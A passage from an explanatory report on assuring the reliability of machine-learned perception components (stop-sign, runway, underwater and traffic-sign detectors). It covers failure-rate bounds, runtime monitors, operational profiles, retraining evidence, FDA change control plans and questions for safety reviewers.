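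They then add other considerations one at a time and calculate the highest failure rate that the test can leave possible:

| Consideration added | Highest failure rate allowed |
|---|---|
| Test results alone | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of use is outside the intended conditions, such as in France or with redesigned signs | 0.15% |
| A runtime check catches at least 30% of failures | 0.21% |
| Satellite positioning detects when the car has left Germany | 0.25% |
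| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

They assume the network always fails outside the intended conditions, because nobody can test it on a representative sample of everything else. They also assume that every wrong label hides a failure. If wrong labels were the only complication, the network would have to miss fewer than 64 signs instead of 149.

Measuring how well a runtime monitor works takes many recorded failures. In the example, the check catches 85 of about 200 failures, or 42.5%, but Kläs and colleagues can credit it with only 30% at their chosen confidence level. The invented developer has recorded about one error, which is almost no evidence for the 99% claimed for its monitor.

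The worst-case assumptions are also much harder to accommodate at the runway detector's target of one error per 10,000 landings. If one label in 1,000 could hide a dangerous error, the allowance for labels would be ten errors per 10,000 landings, and no test result could bring the total down to one. If one landing in 10,000 took place outside the operational design domain without anyone noticing, that landing alone would use up the one error the target permits.

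The stop-sign numbers are illustrative, and Kläs and colleagues had not yet tried the method on a real application. Estimating the share of use outside the intended conditions depends partly on expert judgement. Kläs and colleagues question giving numerical credit to advanced methods of detecting such use, again because no representative sample exists. They also leave the problem of biased and incomplete datasets to later work, so the sum doesn't yet account for gaps that the training and test data share.

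### A reliability model and an underwater vehicle

Dong and colleagues instead combine evidence by dividing all possible inputs into small cells, estimating how often the network is wrong in each, and weighting these estimates by the operational profile, much as the invented developer weighted its test conditions.

Each cell is small enough that every input in it should have the same correct label. To find the error rate in a cell, the method makes many small changes to an input and counts the wrong answers. This supplements the ordinary test result with evidence about small disturbances.

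They tried it on three artificial datasets whose inputs were just two numbers:

| Dataset | Error on test data | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

If the test data reflect real use, the two columns should roughly agree, but for the sparse dataset they differ by a factor of nearly ten. One likely reason is that the method takes the network's most common answer in a cell without data as correct. A network that is wrong throughout an empty cell therefore gets a perfect score for it. Sparse data leave more cells empty, which fits the pattern in the table.

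The stated confidence limit accounts for random variation in the sampling but not for mistakes in the assumptions. In the main example, the upper limit at 97.5% confidence is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891% and far below the test error.

The larger trial used a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipes. A network had to recognise six kinds of object, and the team traced how a wrong answer could bring the vehicle too close to one of them. The space of possible images has far too many cells to check them all, so the team compressed each image into eight numbers, estimated the operational profile from those numbers and tested a random sample of cells.

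Training on deliberately disturbed images lowered the estimated failure rate, even though average precision on ordinary test images fell from about 92% to 85%. In a second trial, with a real ground vehicle recognising traffic signs, the same kind of training cut average precision from about 99% to 80%. Dong and colleagues warn that losing so much ordinary accuracy can make a network less reliable overall. A developer who looked only at accuracy or only at robustness could easily choose the wrong version.

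The underwater trial falls well short of a complete safety case. Dong and colleagues sensibly collected training images in a different simulated pool from the one used for missions, but the same simulator produced both, so any mistake in how it renders light under water would affect training and testing. The compression also blurs the background, so the method might not detect a network's reliance on it. The team assessed only how well the network classified objects, not how accurately it located them, how quickly it detected them or how well it tracked them. They suggest using the record of human divers and remote operators to set a target, but there is too little data on how well people do the job.

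The model makes seven assumptions. One is that the estimates for different cells are independent, which the team admits is hard to justify. The model is more useful for comparing versions of a network than for showing that a network makes at most one error in 10,000.

### When a measure becomes a pass mark

If an authority approved any runway detector with 10,000 recorded landings, full coverage of pairs of conditions and 3,000 clean simulator hours, a detector could pass without anyone having measured how often it fails in a low sun. Ten training aircraft, each landing every ten minutes for six hours a day, could record 10,000 landings at one airport in 28 days of good weather. A few dozen carefully chosen flights could cover the pairs, and the developer could fill the simulator hours with landings in clear daylight.

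A fixed budget is enough to cause this, even if the developer is honest. The rule would also make the measures less informative, because a developer might record 10,000 landings only to reach the total, rather than because earlier tests had revealed gaps.

Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on a single measure is likely to produce systems that meet the acceptance criteria but behave in unintended ways. Using three measures offers little more protection than using one if a developer can easily satisfy all three.

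An authority could make this harder by drawing the simulated landings from the operational profile itself, after the developer has frozen the version. It would have to keep the landings secret and limit the number of attempts. If a developer could submit up to ten versions and learned only whether each had passed, the requirement would rise from 30,000 clean landings to about 53,000. If the developer also learned which landings had failed, it could train on them, and the authority would need a new test.

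A fixed minimum could still be useful for rejecting applications that clearly have too little evidence. It becomes a problem when meeting the minimum is enough for approval.

### What a retrained detector inherits

Suppose the invented developer adds recordings from five new airports and retrains the detector. Agogino and colleagues treat a retrained model as a new model that replaces the old one. The developer can still reuse the evidence that describes the aircraft, the recordings or the simulator rather than the network.

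| Evidence | What the developer can keep |
|---|---|
| Limit of one dangerous error in 10,000 landings | The limit, if the aircraft's use is the same and the monitor works as well as before |
| Coverage of conditions | The list of conditions, with a new score for the larger dataset |
| Estimate for missing conditions | The method of counting, but not the assumed 5% error rate |
| Held-out landings | The recordings, if nobody used them to guide the retraining, but not the old results |
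| Clean simulated landings | The simulator and operational profile, but not the old results |
| 300 matching pairs | The images, but not the finding that the detector responds to both versions in the same way |
| Monitor's 99% catch rate | The test method, but not the figure, because the new network may make different errors |

Full retesting is the safest choice, and for a runway detector much of it takes only computing time. The developer can run the new network on the stored images and repeat the simulated landings. Real landings that nobody has used to make a decision are harder to replace.

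A regression suite is a fixed set of cases that every new version must pass, often including past failures. It takes little effort to run and is good at catching known faults that return. But passing 500 selected cases shows only that a detector can handle those cases, because they are not a random sample of real landings.

The developer can also compare the new version with the old one:

new error rate ≤ old error rate + rate of errors that only the new version makes

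For this comparison, a person has to label only the landings on which the versions disagree, but the number of landings needed stays the same. Even if 30,000 landings contain no new errors, the comparison raises the old limit by up to one error per 10,000 landings.

Past operation is weaker evidence for a product that changes often. The hypothetical fleet of 100 aircraft makes 30,000 landings a year. If the developer updates the detector every three months, each version makes only 7,500 landings. If all of those are without an error, they support a limit of one error in 2,500 landings. The record of earlier versions counts for more if the developer can show that the change was unlikely to make anything worse.

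### Approving changes in advance and watching the results

Since the end of 2022, US law has let medical device manufacturers seek approval for some changes before they make them. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, how it will make and test them, and how they could affect the device's benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. The agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

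A similar plan for the runway detector might allow retraining on new airports but not a change of camera. It could require 30,000 clean simulated landings for each version and set a separate error limit for landings into a low sun. The advantage is that the developer commits to the tests before seeing the results. The plan would also have to provide new test landings, because a developer who used the same 2,000 for ten updates would gradually start choosing versions that did well on them. The planned tests can also miss side effects. Waymo's faulty release changed how its cars predicted other road users' behaviour, and tests of prediction accuracy alone might not have revealed that the cars would pass stopped school buses.

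Hawkins and colleagues want developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update and, while the component is in use, to monitor its inputs, outputs and operating conditions. In one of their examples, a car hands control back to the driver when the light falls below the level its pedestrian detector was designed for.

Monitoring can reveal a bad version fairly quickly. If a new detector made a dangerous error once in 2,000 landings, five times the permitted rate, the fleet of 100 aircraft would have its first such error after about 24 days on average. The developer would notice the error only if it checked the detector's output against another source, such as satellite navigation. By then, the aircraft would already be relying on the faulty version.

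Hawkins and colleagues also describe shadow deployment, in which a new system runs in the real environment while an established one stays in use. This suits a runway detector well, because the new version can process the camera images without affecting the flight. A year of the fleet's landings would be enough to test the target directly, but that would delay each new version by a year.

### Questions for a reviewer

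Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in their safety case templates, distinguish between reasons to believe that a claim is false and reasons to doubt that the evidence supports it. They suggest that a reviewer can find such reasons by building a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. A reviewer of a learned component could start with these questions:

- Does the failure rate use the unit that matters for safety? A detector that misses 5% of images could be harmless or could lose the runway completely in one landing out of 20.
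- How many independent trials does the test contain? One real runway test set had 3,488 images but came from only nine flights.
- What could be missing from the list of conditions? A railway dataset covered 99.7% of its listed pairs but had no label for fog, and the network did much worse when researchers added fog.
- How often does the component fail in conditions it hasn't seen? In the invented case, such conditions make up only 0.4% of landings but could cause twice the permitted number of errors.
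- Do the test conditions occur as often as they do in real use? Xwing's detector failed in 57% of the images chosen for one test, but its estimated failure rate in use was 0.58%.
- Has the simulator reproduced real failures as well as successes? In the indoor driving experiment, it missed all seven failures that occurred in reality.
- Which results depend on the same recordings or simulator? The underwater vehicle's network learned from images made by the simulator that also tested it.
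- Could one cause defeat both the component and its monitor? In the invented case, glare that affects both could raise the rate of misleading guidance sixfold.
- Did the developer set the rules before the test? Reclassifying a single error in 30,000 landings can make the supported limit look about a third lower.
- Which version produced each result, and what shows that a fix worked? Most of the school-bus incidents that NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had completed its fix.
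- Would the next planned test reduce the largest source of doubt? In the invented case, another 30 hours spent recreating real landings could achieve far more than 300,000 hours of ordinary simulation.
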